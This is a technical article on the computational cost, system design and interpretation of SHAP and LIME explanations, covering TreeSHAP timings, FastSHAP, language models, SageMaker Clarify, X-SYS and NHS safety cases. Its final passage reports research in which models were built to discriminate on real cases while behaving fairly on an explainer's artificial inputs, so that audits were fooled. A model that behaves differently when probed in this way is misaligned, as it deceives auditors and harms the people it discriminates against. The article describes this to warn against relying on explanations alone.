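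For ordinary neural networks, the model-specific shortcuts are approximations. DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's outputs for the input being explained and for a reference case, passes it backwards layer by layer, and divides it among the input features. DeepSHAP averages the results over several reference cases. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *ONNXExplainer*, a project at the payments company Visa, noticed that the standard implementation repeated computations. With five reference cases, it ran the input being explained through the network five times. Running it once and storing the references' intermediate results in advance improved explanation latency by up to 500% on four image networks. These shortcuts require someone to write the backward step for every type of operation, and the explainer works only for networks built from those operations.

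### The same accuracy at 476 times the cost

TreeSHAP runs in polynomial time, but how long it takes still varies enormously. Tolay measured it on a task where speed matters, detecting attacks on internet-connected devices. The data came from CICIoT2023, a public collection of traffic from 105 devices, with 39 features per record. More than half of the 46.8 million raw records were exact duplicates. Tolay removed the duplicates, and any records whose copies had conflicting labels, so that no training record would reappear in the test set. This left 20.6 million records.

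A decision tree, a random forest (many separately trained trees whose answers are averaged) and an XGBoost model were trained on the same five million records. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, all three scored between 0.981 and 0.984 on F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. TreeSHAP then generated explanations for 5,000 cases from each model.

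| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 1 | 150 | 300 |
| Maximum depth | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| False alarms, as a share of harmless records | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Seconds to predict 5,000 cases | 0.0004 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Seconds to explain 5,000 cases | 5.6 | 701 | 1.5 |
| Average overlap of top-five features after a small change | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

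Explaining the forest took 476 times as long as explaining the XGBoost model. Tolay timed the 5,000-case explanations only once, but three runs on 1,000 cases gave the same ratio. Tree depth probably explains much of the difference, since TreeSHAP's running time rises with the number of end values and with the square of the depth. The single deep tree took almost four times as long to explain as 300 shallow ones. Software differences may also contribute, and the study did not separate the two effects.

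The last row of the table comes from a stability test on 100 cases. Tolay nudged nine continuous features, typically by about 1% of the interquartile range, and kept only the altered cases for which the model's predicted class stayed the same and its confidence moved by at most 0.05. Overlap is the number of features in both top-five lists divided by the number in either. The median overlap for XGBoost was 4/6, or 0.67, which means that one of the five features changed. The median for the other two models was 1, so the two lists contained the same five features in at least half the pairs.

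The model that took the least computation to explain also had the least stable explanations. The ranking of all 39 features barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 for XGBoost, but an analyst who reads only the top five would notice the difference. In all three models, the sizes of the scores also changed more for attacks than for harmless traffic, and attacks are what analysts most need to understand.

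### Explaining only some cases

Tolay also tested whether the detector could save time by explaining fewer predictions. Explaining only predicted attacks cut the work on the balanced test by about 51%, but left out every attack the model had missed. Explaining only uncertain predictions, those with an attack probability between 0.4 and 0.6, cut the work by more than 99.5% but covered almost no attacks. The model had assigned very low attack probabilities to most of the attacks it missed.

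The compromise was to explain every predicted attack, plus any record predicted to be harmless whose risk score was above a very low threshold. For XGBoost the threshold was 0.65%, set on separate data so that the explanations would cover about 95% of missed attacks. On the balanced test this reduced the work by 15% to 23%, depending on the model. Lowering the coverage target to 90% reduced it by 28% to 32%.

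On the full test set, where 95% of records were attacks, the saving at 95% coverage fell to between 1.7% and 2.6%. Tolay projects that explaining all 3.1 million records would take 120 hours for the forest, so selection would save about three hours. Switching to XGBoost would cut the total to 15 minutes.

Explaining only the flagged cases would save more in other settings. Attacks are presumably rare on most real networks, and a lender that refuses one applicant in five could make 80% fewer model calls by explaining only refusals, though it would then have no explanations for the loans it approved by mistake.

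### Training a network to produce the scores

A learned explainer moves the computation from each explanation to a single training run. FastSHAP (Jethani et al.) trains a neural network to output all of a case's scores at once.

The network can be trained without correct SHAP scores. At each step, the program picks a case and a random coalition, and the network outputs a score for each feature. The scores of the features in the coalition should add up, as closely as a linear fit allows, to the difference between the model's prediction for that coalition and its baseline prediction. The program measures the error and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. Over many cases and coalitions, this minimises the same weighted error as KernelSHAP's regression, but for all cases together.

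By default the method also trains a surrogate model that accepts inputs with gaps, so each coalition takes one prediction instead of an average over background rows. This brings the scores closer to Lundberg and Lee's original definition. However, a feature that the explained model never uses can then get a nonzero score if it carries information about one that the model does use.

For images, Jethani and colleagues divided each picture into a 14 by 14 grid and scored the 196 squares. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 images, or 27 seconds each. FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes after 694 minutes of training. The training time pays for itself after

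693.57 ÷ (0.45369 − 0.00004) ≈ 1,530 images

On Imagenette, which has fewer but larger photographs, training took 146 minutes. KernelSHAP needed more than a minute per image, so training saved time once there were more than about 135 images to explain.

But KernelSHAP is slow. DeepSHAP explained the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 5.4 minutes, so FastSHAP would have to explain about 130,000 images to save as much time over DeepSHAP as its training took. A bank that can look inside its network, and so can use DeepSHAP, may replace the model before reaching that number, and FastSHAP needs a new explainer trained for each new model.

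FastSHAP's explanations were good but not always better than those of other methods. Computing exact scores for images was infeasible, so the tests removed the squares that each method rated as important and measured how quickly accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP did best. In the opposite test, which kept only the important squares, KernelSHAP did better than FastSHAP when it used the same surrogate model. For images, FastSHAP also ran without the correction that makes scores add up to the prediction, so it lost local accuracy. If a sampled explanation looks doubtful, the user can make more model calls to get a more precise one, whereas running FastSHAP again gives the same answer.

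### Language models

Each call costs more when the model being explained is a language model. The features are pieces of the input text, and someone has to choose their size. If every word of a 1,000-word document is a feature, even removing the words one at a time takes 1,001 calls, and a regression on 512 coalitions cannot determine 1,000 scores. Treating each paragraph as a feature solves this, but the reader then can't tell which words in a paragraph mattered.

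In text, unlike in tables, the explainer can leave a word out, so it doesn't need background data, which would multiply the calls. It can also replace the word with a placeholder, which keeps the other words in position, but many language models weren't trained with such placeholders. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared the two on a small model and found that placeholders gave worse explanations: removing the top-ranked words changed the prediction less. But deletion can leave ungrammatical text. Some newer methods instead use a second language model to write fluent variants, which adds that model's calls to the total.

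Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a word or part of a word. A question about a 2,000-token document uses 2,000 input tokens. Coalitions keep half of the text on average, so explaining the answer with 512 of them uses about 512,000 input tokens, plus the instructions, repeated in every call.

Generating output can take even more time. Delaunay ran Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on a test of detecting malicious instructions. It answered in 0.11 seconds when it produced a single token, about one second when it filled in a structured form, and 29 seconds when it reasoned in writing first. At 29 seconds each, 512 coalitions run one after another would take about four hours.

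Five of the seven decision models produced a full 512-coalition explanation in 13 to 54 seconds on one consumer graphics card. The larger Nimble-9B took 290 seconds, and Qwen3.5-4B took 135 seconds when answering with a single token. Most of the time saved comes from not generating text. A decision model built on the same network as Qwen3.5-4B was no faster per call than Qwen3.5-4B answering with one token.

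Explaining a model's single-token answer costs less than explaining the answer it gives after reasoning, but the two answers can differ, so an explanation of the first may not apply to the second. On HANS, a test of misleading sentence pairs, Qwen3.5-4B was right 89% of the time with one token and 99.5% of the time when it finished its reasoning. Sending several questions in one call also saves money, but in Delaunay's tests this changed 15% of Nimble-9B's answers to multiple-choice questions.

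If the answer is free text, the explainer must also convert it to a number. TokenSHAP, a 2024 method, removes parts of the prompt and measures how similar the new answer is to the old one. Hosted models may answer the same prompt differently each time, which adds noise unrelated to the removed words. The decision models in the audit returned identical probabilities every time, so the program could store results and reuse them.

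### Cheap methods and redundant words

Leave-one-out takes the fewest model calls. It removes each word in turn and records how far the probability falls, which takes one call per word and one for the original text. Delaunay compared it with KernelSHAP on 100 texts, and KernelSHAP was clearly better at finding words whose removal changed the prediction.

An invented emergency-room note described sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model gave a 98.7% probability that the patient needed immediate care. Each sign of a stroke was enough on its own for a high probability, so removing any one word changed it by less than a percentage point. Leave-one-out ranked "glasses" and "arrived" among the five most important words. KernelSHAP, which also removes words in groups, ranked "slurred", "sudden" and "droop" in its top five, though "ambulance" came second.

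In a more controlled test, Delaunay gave the models a rule that a note was urgent if it contained either of two code words, so the right words were known in advance. The top-ranked words were correct 64% of the time for leave-one-out, 74% for LIME, and 97% to 99% for the SHAP variants. When only one code word mattered, every method found it at least 95% of the time, so a method that makes few model calls may be enough if the text contains no redundant evidence.

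Rankings from 512 coalitions still contain some noise: with a log-odds version of KernelSHAP, they had a correlation of 0.86 with rankings from 1,024. Word scores also give little information about how words combine. On sentence pairs from a language-inference test, adding up the scores reproduced only about 3% of the variation in probability between coalitions in the median case.

Measuring interactions between all the words would be far too expensive. Delaunay took the five top-ranked words and evaluated all 32 of their coalitions. To find out whether two words a and b are redundant or work only together, four calls are enough:

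v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

Here v is the model's output when only the listed words remain. The result is negative if either word is enough by itself and positive if the model needs both. In the planted tests, the sign was correct in 98% to 100% of cases. But someone has to identify the two words first, and the method misses any pair that never reaches the top five.

Methods that exploit sparse interactions search more widely, assuming that only a few combinations of words have much effect and that a modest sample can reveal them. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues introduced in 2025, fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions and extracts the important combinations from the trees. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, it estimates Shapley scores more accurately than KernelSHAP with fewer than five evaluations per feature, or 250 for a text of 50 words. With more evaluations,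 the two perform about equally well.

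## What an explanation service adds to a production system

A bank that only wants predictions needs one program, which holds the model, takes in an application and returns a score. KServe is an open-source system for running models, and its *Data Plane* documentation lists this program, the predictor, as the only required component. The explainer is an optional second program that calls the predictor. It needs its own storage and records, which somebody has to maintain for as long as the bank gives explanations.

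### One request, part by part

Suppose a loan officer opens a refused application and clicks "Explain". Access control checks whether this officer may see an explanation for this customer. A gateway then sends the request to the explanation service instead of the predictor. In KServe, the address of such a request ends in ":explain". TrustyAI's *KServe explainer* describes an add-on that can answer these requests with LIME or SHAP.

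The explanation service needs the application exactly as the model scored it. If it looks up the customer's balance again a week later, the balance may have changed, so the bank has to store the inputs to every decision it may need to explain. The bank also has to store background data, usually records of real customers, where the service can reach it.

Next, the service builds its altered applications and sends them to the model. Sending so many calls to the predictor that scores live customers could slow it down, so the bank will probably want a separate copy of the model. The copy must be the version that made the decision, and the altered applications must go through the same preparation as real ones, such as converting a postcode into a region.

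If several officers request explanations at once, a queue holds the requests until the model copy is free. A result store keeps each finished explanation, so an officer who asks about the same refusal again sees the same scores. Recomputing them would repeat the work and could change the scores because of sampling noise.

The user interface turns the scores into a chart or sentences, and a log records who asked, about which decision, and what they saw. The interface takes thought to design. In 2023, Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, considered adding explanations to a model that predicts whether other editors will undo an edit. In the Wikimedia Phabricator discussion *Investigate Explainer for Revert-Risk model*, one contributor doubted that raw SHAP scores would suit readers and suggested rescaling them or adding up those that concerned the same thing, such as the text or the user.

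### On demand or overnight

The officer in this example has to wait for the explanation. When a Wikimedia engineer ran KServe's sample text classifier with an explainer in a test environment, one explanation took 14.3 seconds. That was a single run on a small setup, but it took far longer than the roughly one second that *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) gives as the limit for not interrupting a user's train of thought.

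The alternative is to compute explanations in an overnight batch and load them from the result store when the officer opens an application. Nobody is waiting for the computation, so the explainer can use more coalitions and return less noisy scores. The batch can also run on machines that are idle at night. But most of the explanations may go unread, and an application that arrives at noon has no explanation until the next day. The batch also can't cover questions that nobody anticipated, such as what the model would have predicted for a smaller loan.

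On-demand explanation avoids this waste, but the bank needs enough capacity for the busiest hour. Many organisations could reasonably combine the two by explaining every refusal overnight and other decisions only when somebody asks.

Financial firms differ on when they need explanations. Zhao and colleagues at Visa argue that consumer finance needs them immediately, as part of the prediction itself, while the British lender Zopa was content to produce them later and separately.

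### Amazon SageMaker Clarify

Zopa used Clarify, an explanation and bias-checking service that Amazon launched in December 2020 on SageMaker, its platform for building and running models. In *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe how they built it. Because Clarify is their own product, their account is more reliable on the engineering problems than on how well it served customers.

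SageMaker's customers trained many kinds of model, so the builders of SageMaker Clarify wanted one method that would explain them all. They chose KernelSHAP because it is model-agnostic, and also cited its theoretical properties and benchmarks in which it did better than LIME. They knew that TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP were more efficient, but accepted slower explanations to cover more models. Clarify used KernelSHAP even in their credit example, where the model was built with XGBoost and TreeSHAP could have explained it exactly.

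The 2021 service worked in batches. The customer supplied a dataset and a configuration file, and Clarify started a group of machines, computed the scores and saved them as files. It also started separate model servers to answer the explainer's calls, so the calls didn't slow down the customer's live model. This also kept thousands of invented applicants from being counted as real ones in the live model's performance statistics. Customers could use Clarify without changing their deployed models.

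The builders kept the model and the explanation job on separate servers because some models can't run locally and because they could then choose the number of machines for each independently. Running the model inside the explanation job would have avoided the network traffic between the two.

The explainer could still overload the servers it had started. The team tuned how many cases to send in each request and made failed requests wait longer before each retry. Amazon's standard software didn't retry some errors that the team thought worth retrying, so they extended its rules. They also had to find the right size for each task. Early explanation tasks took an hour, so a failure near the end wasted most of that time, and most machines stood idle while the last few tasks finished. In the bias jobs, tasks that were too small failed because they hit limits on connecting to the model.

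To measure speed, the team copied 1,000 German credit applications until they had enough cases:

| Cases explained | Processing machines | Model servers | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 16 minutes | $0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 90 minutes | $0.71 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 811 minutes | $6.43 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 2 | 197 minutes | under $6.43 |

Doubling the number of machines made the job four times as fast, which surprised the builders. The single-machine version had left some processor cores idle, and the new version used them all. Speed also depended on the ratio of model servers to processing machines. With one model server for ten processing machines, the explainer spent its time waiting for the model.

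Explaining 100,000 cases cost $6.43, or less than a hundredth of a cent each. Customers found the wait more frustrating than the cost, although most of their jobs were much shorter than the test. Half of the explanation jobs finished within five minutes and 99% within 103 minutes. These figures are for a small table of credit data at 2021 prices, and they would be much higher for a language model.

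### Configuration errors

Many early failures came from the configuration files, which customers wrote by hand, rather than from SHAP. Some customers wrote files that the program couldn't read. Others wrote valid files that named the wrong column or label, which is probably worse because the job can finish normally and return a misleading chart.

The team had expected documentation to prevent such errors, and called this their biggest lesson about usability. They replaced free typing with menus and code that built the file. SageMaker's automatic model-building tool also began to configure Clarify itself, and soon accounted for 54% of explanation jobs. These and other changes helped cut failure rates by 75%.

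Clarify tried to detect whether a file had a header row and whether a column held numbers or categories. This was convenient for most customers, but the guesses were wrong for some. For example, a program could easily mistake branch codes such as 101 and 102 for quantities.

### Zopa's fraud model

Zopa's fraud model scored applications in real time as part of the system that customers used. It used several dozen features, including application details, the applicant's device and behaviour on the site. The explanations ran in a separate analytical environment because, according to Hardt and colleagues, they needed a lot of computation and could tolerate delay.

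For each job, Clarify started a temporary copy of the model, used it to make millions of predictions on altered cases, and stored the SHAP scores for every application. Zopa's data scientists averaged the scores to check and monitor the model. When the model flagged an application as likely fraud, they reported the features with the highest scores to the underwriter assessing the application.

This approach suits a process in which a person investigates flagged cases. It would not help a customer who wanted to know immediately why an application had stalled. It also requires a data scientist to work between the scores and the person using them, and that work doesn't appear in any table of machine costs.

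### Alerts when the ranking changes

Clarify could also rerun its explanations on a schedule, such as every hour, and compare the new ranking of features with one saved before launch. It compared them using nDCG, a score used to judge the order of search results. Clarify divided each feature's saved importance by log₂(position + 1), where position is the feature's place in the new ranking, and added up the results. It then divided this sum by the same sum computed with the saved order. A score of 1 means the order is unchanged, and Clarify sent an alert if the score fell below 0.90.

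For example, a model might have three features with saved importances of 50 for missed payments, 30 for credit utilisation and 20 for income. The original order gives a total of 50 + 30/1.585 + 20/2, or 78.9. If utilisation overtakes missed payments, the total falls to 71.5 and the score is 0.91. Clarify sends no alert, even though the most important feature has changed. If the order reverses completely, the score is 0.81 and Clarify sends an alert.

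The score also ignores changes in the importances that don't affect their order. The importance of missed payments could grow from half of the total to nearly all of it, and the score would still be 1. A bank that relies on these alerts should set the threshold by testing it on changes it would want to detect, and should probably track the importances too. An alert also doesn't identify the cause. If the model hasn't changed, the applicants may have changed, or the new sample may just be small.

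### What became of the service

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, later offered explanations on demand too. According to AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify*, the explainer runs on the machine that serves the model, calls the model, and returns the prediction and the scores together. This gives up some of the separation in the 2021 design. A filter can restrict which records the service explains, but AWS's *ClarifyExplainerConfig* notes that explanations are on by default, so a team that leaves the filter empty may pay for many explanations that nobody reads.

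AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS's *Clarify availability change* says the company plans no new features. AWS recommends replacing it with the SHAP library, which Clarify uses, plus sample code and other Amazon services for scheduling jobs, storing results, sending alerts and drawing dashboards. AWS has also closed SageMaker's Model Monitor, which included Clarify's drift checks, to new customers (*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*).

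Google Cloud stopped adding features to its explanation service, Vertex Explainable AI, on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. It suggests that users consider the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries instead.

Both libraries are free, but most of the work Hardt and colleagues describe in building Clarify went into the system around the score computation, including retries, task sizes, configuration and monitoring. New AWS customers now have to assemble and maintain that system themselves, with AWS's sample code as a starting point.

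### X-SYS, a plan for the whole system

Labarta and colleagues argue that explanation research has produced plenty of methods and too little guidance on building systems around them. X-SYS is their reference architecture, a general plan that a team adapts to its own case. It has five components:

- **User-interface services** show explanations and turn clicks into requests.
- **Explanation services** run LIME, SHAP or other methods.
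- **Model services** supply predictions from a known version of the model, and its internal values if a method needs them.
- **Data services** store inputs, background data, finished explanations and their histories.
- **Orchestration and governance** routes requests between the others, caches results, checks permissions and keeps the audit log.

The plan is built around four qualities, each addressing a problem in deployment. Labarta and colleagues illustrate them with a practitioner who uses LIME to debug a medical model. The system needs responsiveness because slow explanations interrupt the work. It needs traceability because the practitioner, comparing two cases, can't tell which version of the model produced the bad result. It needs adaptability because adding another explanation method means rebuilding the software, and scalability because other groups want explanations at the same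 time.

These qualities can conflict. A cache makes the system responsive, but after a model update it may return explanations of the old model unless every entry carries a version number. In X-SYS, requests for stored results and version information therefore pass through the governance component. The five components don't have to be separate programs, and a small team could put them all in one.

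X-SYS has had little testing. Labarta and colleagues built one system with it, SemanticLens, which lets users search for concepts inside image models and turn parts of the model up or down. SemanticLens prepares the material that is slow to compute at startup and answers searches from stored files, much like an overnight batch. But it depends on the model's internals, so it is weak evidence about a service that can only send inputs to a model and collect outputs. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured the four qualities under realistic load or shown that X-SYS helps the people who design such systems. For now, X-SYS is most useful as a checklist of what a team might forget.

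### Reproducing an explanation

If a customer complains 18 months after a refusal and the bank wants to recompute the explanation, it needs the original application, the version of the model that scored it and the same background data. It also needs the explainer's settings, such as the number of coalitions and whether the scores are in probabilities or log-odds. KernelSHAP and LIME sample at random, so the bank must have kept the random seed, which fixes the sequence of random choices. It must also have recorded the explainer's version, because default settings can change between releases.

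Keeping the model file may not be enough, since old models often run only with old versions of other software. If a vendor hosts the model and has replaced it, the bank can't recompute its explanations. Users of Vertex Explainable AI won't be able to recompute theirs after March 2027. The safest course is to save the explanation itself when the decision is made, with a record of how the explainer produced it. AWS advises Clarify customers who need their old results for audits to leave the files in storage.

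A bank that expects disputes will want to save its explanations as a record of what it said at the time, and also be able to recompute them so that somebody can check whether they were right.

### When the model changes

Retraining a model can change its explanations without changing its accuracy. Suppose a bank's data include missed card payments and missed payments on all accounts, which nearly always rise and fall together. If the old model uses the first and the retrained model uses the second, their predictions and accuracy will be almost identical. But when SHAP handles missing features by overwriting their values, the first feature's whole score moves to the second. Two applicants with the same history, one refused just before the update and the other a week later, would get different main reasons.

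Two models with similar accuracy can also make different decisions about the same person. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The first learned from all patients, and the second from only those who had not needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours. Their accuracy differed only slightly, but for one test patient the first predicted readiness, while the second correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator. The researchers chose this patient from the cases where the networks disagreed, so the example doesn't show how often such disagreements occur.

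Jia and colleagues conclude that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update a model. A lender would then need a new reference ranking for its alerts and probably new background data, and it would have to check that any standard wording for refusal letters still fits. The explanations of past decisions should stay as they are, because they describe the model that made those decisions.

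### Checking the explainer

The explainer can fail even when the model works correctly. An engineer may load the wrong background file, or two columns may be swapped in the data sent to the model copy. The bank therefore has to test the explainer as well, and repeat the tests after every upgrade.

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks to run before a clinical model goes into use. In the SHAP check, a model passes if, for at least 80% of patients, the patient's most important feature is among the three most important across all patients. A separate check allows the model 500 milliseconds to predict a full batch of patients. The limit doesn't cover explanations, so a team would have to time those separately.

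Bellibatlu and colleagues say that the SHAP check measures self-consistency, not faithfulness. A broken explainer that returned the same scores for everybody would pass with 100%, while a good explainer might fail if the model rightly relies on rare test results that matter a lot to a few patients. The check can alert a team to something odd, but passing it is weak evidence that the scores are right.

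Other simple tests catch more. The team can confirm that SHAP scores add up to the prediction, and rerun some explanations with different seeds to see how much they change. It can also explain a small model whose correct scores it already knows. "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, used this kind of test. If the small model's explanation changes after a software upgrade, the team has found a problem before any customer sees it.

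### Explanations as safety evidence

In England's National Health Service (NHS), two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, require evidence that health software is safe. The evidence includes a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and the measures against it, and a safety case, which gives the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both standards assume software that behaves predictably, and neither defines how to document the reasoning of a machine-learning model.

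*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes to fill that gap without creating new documents. Its framework, which is the work of one independent researcher and not an NHS standard, adds explanations at five points: identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling the remaining risks, and monitoring the model after release.

Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Averaged SHAP scores showed that the model relied heavily on age and white blood cell count and gave little weight to lactate and breathing rate. It might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, and this risk was recorded in the hazard log. After retraining on more data, SHAP showed a better balance between the features. LIME explanations of single cases matched what doctors would expect,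 and clinicians reviewed contrasting examples. The monitoring plan included regular checks for changes in the explanations.

The first step is the most convincing, because a surprising ranking gave the safety team a specific failure to look for, which an accuracy figure would not have done. The evidence from after retraining is weaker. A more even ranking doesn't show that the model now catches the unusual patients; only testing it on such patients would. Gigiu accepts that explanations should support tests of performance, bias and safety and can't replace them. Jia and colleagues likewise find that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not enough to assure safety.

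Much of the proposal is about record-keeping. Each chart or score would be kept under version control and tied to a hash of the model or data. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. An auditor could then confirm that a chart in the safety case was made from the model in use on the ward. Because SHAP and LIME results vary with their settings, the record would also include a measure of stability.

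Gigiu warns that changing a language model's prompt or safety rules can alter its stated reasons while its accuracy appears the same, so the hospital would also have to keep versions of both. Nobody has yet tried the framework in a live NHS service, and Gigiu suggests starting with lower-risk uses such as help with clinical documents. Nobody knows how much work all this would add for a hospital's safety officers.

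### What explanations can reveal

A detailed explanation gives away information about the model and the data behind it. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model. If the explainer overwrites missing features with background values, a feature's SHAP score is

weight × (applicant's value − average value in the background data)

Suppose an applicant with an income of £20,000 gets a score of +0.06 for income, and another with £30,000 gets +0.02. The score falls by 0.04 for each extra £10,000, which is the model's weight for income. It would reach zero at £35,000, so that is the average income in the background data. Anyone who sees both explanations can therefore work out the weight and the average. If the background data is a single real customer, the average is that customer's income.

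For boosted trees the relationship is not linear, so an outsider would need many more explanations to trace it, but someone who can submit applications freely could collect them. Example-based explanations reveal data more directly, because a loan officer who is shown a similar past customer sees that person's record.

The explanation service is also another place personal data can leak from, because it holds background records, copies of applications and logs of what people looked at. Clarify allowed customers to restrict access and encrypt data, but Hardt and colleagues found that customers with strict security requirements needed worked examples to set this up.

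Labarta and colleagues recommend setting access by role, with full detail for developers and selected explanations for end users. A bank could give applicants the main reasons without exact scores and limit how many explanations one account can request. This leaks less information, but it also tells honest applicants less. X-SYS offers little concrete guidance on privacy or security, as its designers admit. Explanations can also be manipulated to misrepresent which features a model relies on, so an auditor should not depend on them alone.

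### What a modular explainer saves

Defenders of model-agnostic methods can reply that a bank has to build all this only once, because the gateway, result store and logs can stay when the model changes. Clarify supports this, since it explained customers' models without changing how they ran, and so does Wikimedia's trial. An engineer on Wikimedia Phabricator objected to TreeSHAP because the explainer would have to load the model itself, repeat the predictor's work and use a lot of resources. A model-agnostic explainer could call the existing predictor.

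Joining the model and its explainer more tightly also has advantages. Zhao and colleagues save a neural network and its explainer as a single file, so one deployment delivers both and the bank can't pair a new model with an old explainer by mistake. But every new model needs a new file, and the method works only for neural networks.

The modular design saves software work, but the bank still has to repeat its checks when it changes models. The connection between explainer and model can also change for reasons outside the bank's control. For example, KServe's newer request protocol, V2, doesn't support V1's ":explain" address, so a team that moves to V2 has to find another way to request explanations, even if its model stays the same.

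## What a feature score does and does not tell its reader

In the worked example with three features, SHAP gave missed payments 27.3 of the 50 points between the baseline of 10% and the applicant's predicted risk of 60%. Replacing missed payments alone with background values lowers the predicted risk by 36 points, to 24%, but a loan officer could easily conclude from the SHAP score that it would fall by only 27.3 points.

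| Feature | SHAP score | Fall in risk when the explainer replaces only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 27.3 | 36 |
| Credit utilisation | 17.3 | 26 |
| Account age | 5.3 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 72 |

A SHAP score averages a feature's contribution over every coalition of features, including those in which the other features are missing, although this applicant has values for all of them. Missed payments and utilisation together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing either one also removes their joint effect, so the separate falls in risk add up to more than 50.

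Even the 36 points are an average over background values. To find the effect of having one missed payment instead of three, someone has to change the input from three to one and run the model again.

### The direction of a change

A positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show this with a one-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and has a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a score of +2. Since 2 is the maximum output, a person who increased x in the hope of a higher output would get a lower one, such as 1 at x = 2.

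Features with equal scores can also have very different effects. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average 0. A case with values of 1 and 10 gets an output of 10, and SHAP gives each feature 5. Raising the first feature by one would double the output to 20, while raising the second by one would increase it only to 11. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley's rule suits models that add up separate effects and is much less meaningful for others. Their multiplying model is an extreme case, because neither feature has any effect on the average output until the other is known. In the loan example, the features' separate effects account for more than half of the 50 points, so the scores are still a rough guide to what each feature does.

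According to Sarpong and Commey, even published applied papers have mistakenly claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.

### Compared with whom, and in what units

Suppose a model calculates an applicant's percentage risk by starting at 70, subtracting 1 for each £1,000 of income and adding 8 for each missed payment. An applicant with an income of £26,000 and two missed payments has a predicted risk of 60%. The earlier formula for linear models, weight × (applicant's value − background average), gives these SHAP scores for three sets of background data.

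| Background data | Average income | Average missed payments | Baseline prediction | Score for income | Score for missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | £36,000 | 0.5 | 38% | +10 | +12 |
| Approved applicants | £44,000 | 0.25 | 28% | +18 | +14 |
| Refused applicants | £20,000 | 1 | 58% | −6 | +8 |

This applicant's high risk has three correct explanations under the same model, each based on a comparison with a different group. Missed payments are the main reason in the comparison with all applicants, and income is the main reason in the comparison with approved applicants. In the comparison with refused applicants, income counts in this applicant's favour.

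A score of zero is just as easy to misread. If the background were all past applicants, someone earning exactly £36,000 would get a score of zero for income, even though earning another £10,000 would lower their predicted risk by 10 points.

Kumar and colleagues draw on social science research finding that people explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not describe anyone. If a model gives 80% of applicants a risk of 5% and the rest a risk of 90%, the average is 22%, which is not close to any applicant's risk. A refused applicant would probably find a comparison with approved applicants more natural. Sarpong and Commey don't consider it a fault that the scores depend on the background, provided the analyst states which background they used and doesn't present the scores as the only correct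 ones.

How to read a score also depends on its units. Some explainers report log-odds by default, and a score of +1 on that scale raises a risk from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. Readers also can't convert each score into percentage points separately, because the result depends on the order in which they count the features. Suppose the baseline is 10% and two features score +1 and +1.6, which brings the prediction to 60%. The feature with +1 adds 13 points if counted first and 24 if counted last.

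### Features that move together

Suppose the bank records missed payments twice, once from its own accounts and once from a credit bureau, and the two columns always agree. Training could split the weight of 8 into 4 for each column without changing any prediction. With all past applicants as the baseline, the score of +12 would become two scores of +6, and income, at +10, would move to the top of the list. A reader who looks only at the ranking would underestimate how much missed payments matter.

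Here the reader can simply add the two scores back together. Most related features overlap only partly, and then the scores depend on how the explainer fills in missing values. The two main ways of doing this define the value of a coalition S differently:

marginal: v(S) = the average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from the background whatever x_S is

conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X) over cases where X_S = x_S

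Here x_S denotes the applicant's values for the features in S, and X_rest denotes the other features. Marginal scores, which many papers call interventional, come from overwriting values, as KernelSHAP does. Conditional scores, which many papers call observational, follow Lundberg and Lee's original definition.

A model that uses only the two missed-payment columns illustrates the difference. It predicts 50% if both columns show missed payments and 10% if neither does, and half of the applicants are in each group. No real applicant has missed payments in only one column, but the marginal method creates such applicants. The table gives the scores for an applicant with missed payments in both columns, under three models that give the same prediction for every real applicant.

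| Prediction if only the bank's column shows missed payments | Prediction if only the bureau's column does | Marginal scores (bank, bureau) | Conditional scores (bank, bureau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | +20, 0 | +10, +10 |
| 10% | 50% | 0, +20 | +10, +10 |
| 90% | 10% | +30, −10 | +10, +10 |

The third row is the best argument against marginal scores. The bureau's column gets −10 only because of the model's predictions for people who can't exist, and training gave the model no information about them. Kumar and colleagues note that a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial cases, so the explanations looked fair.

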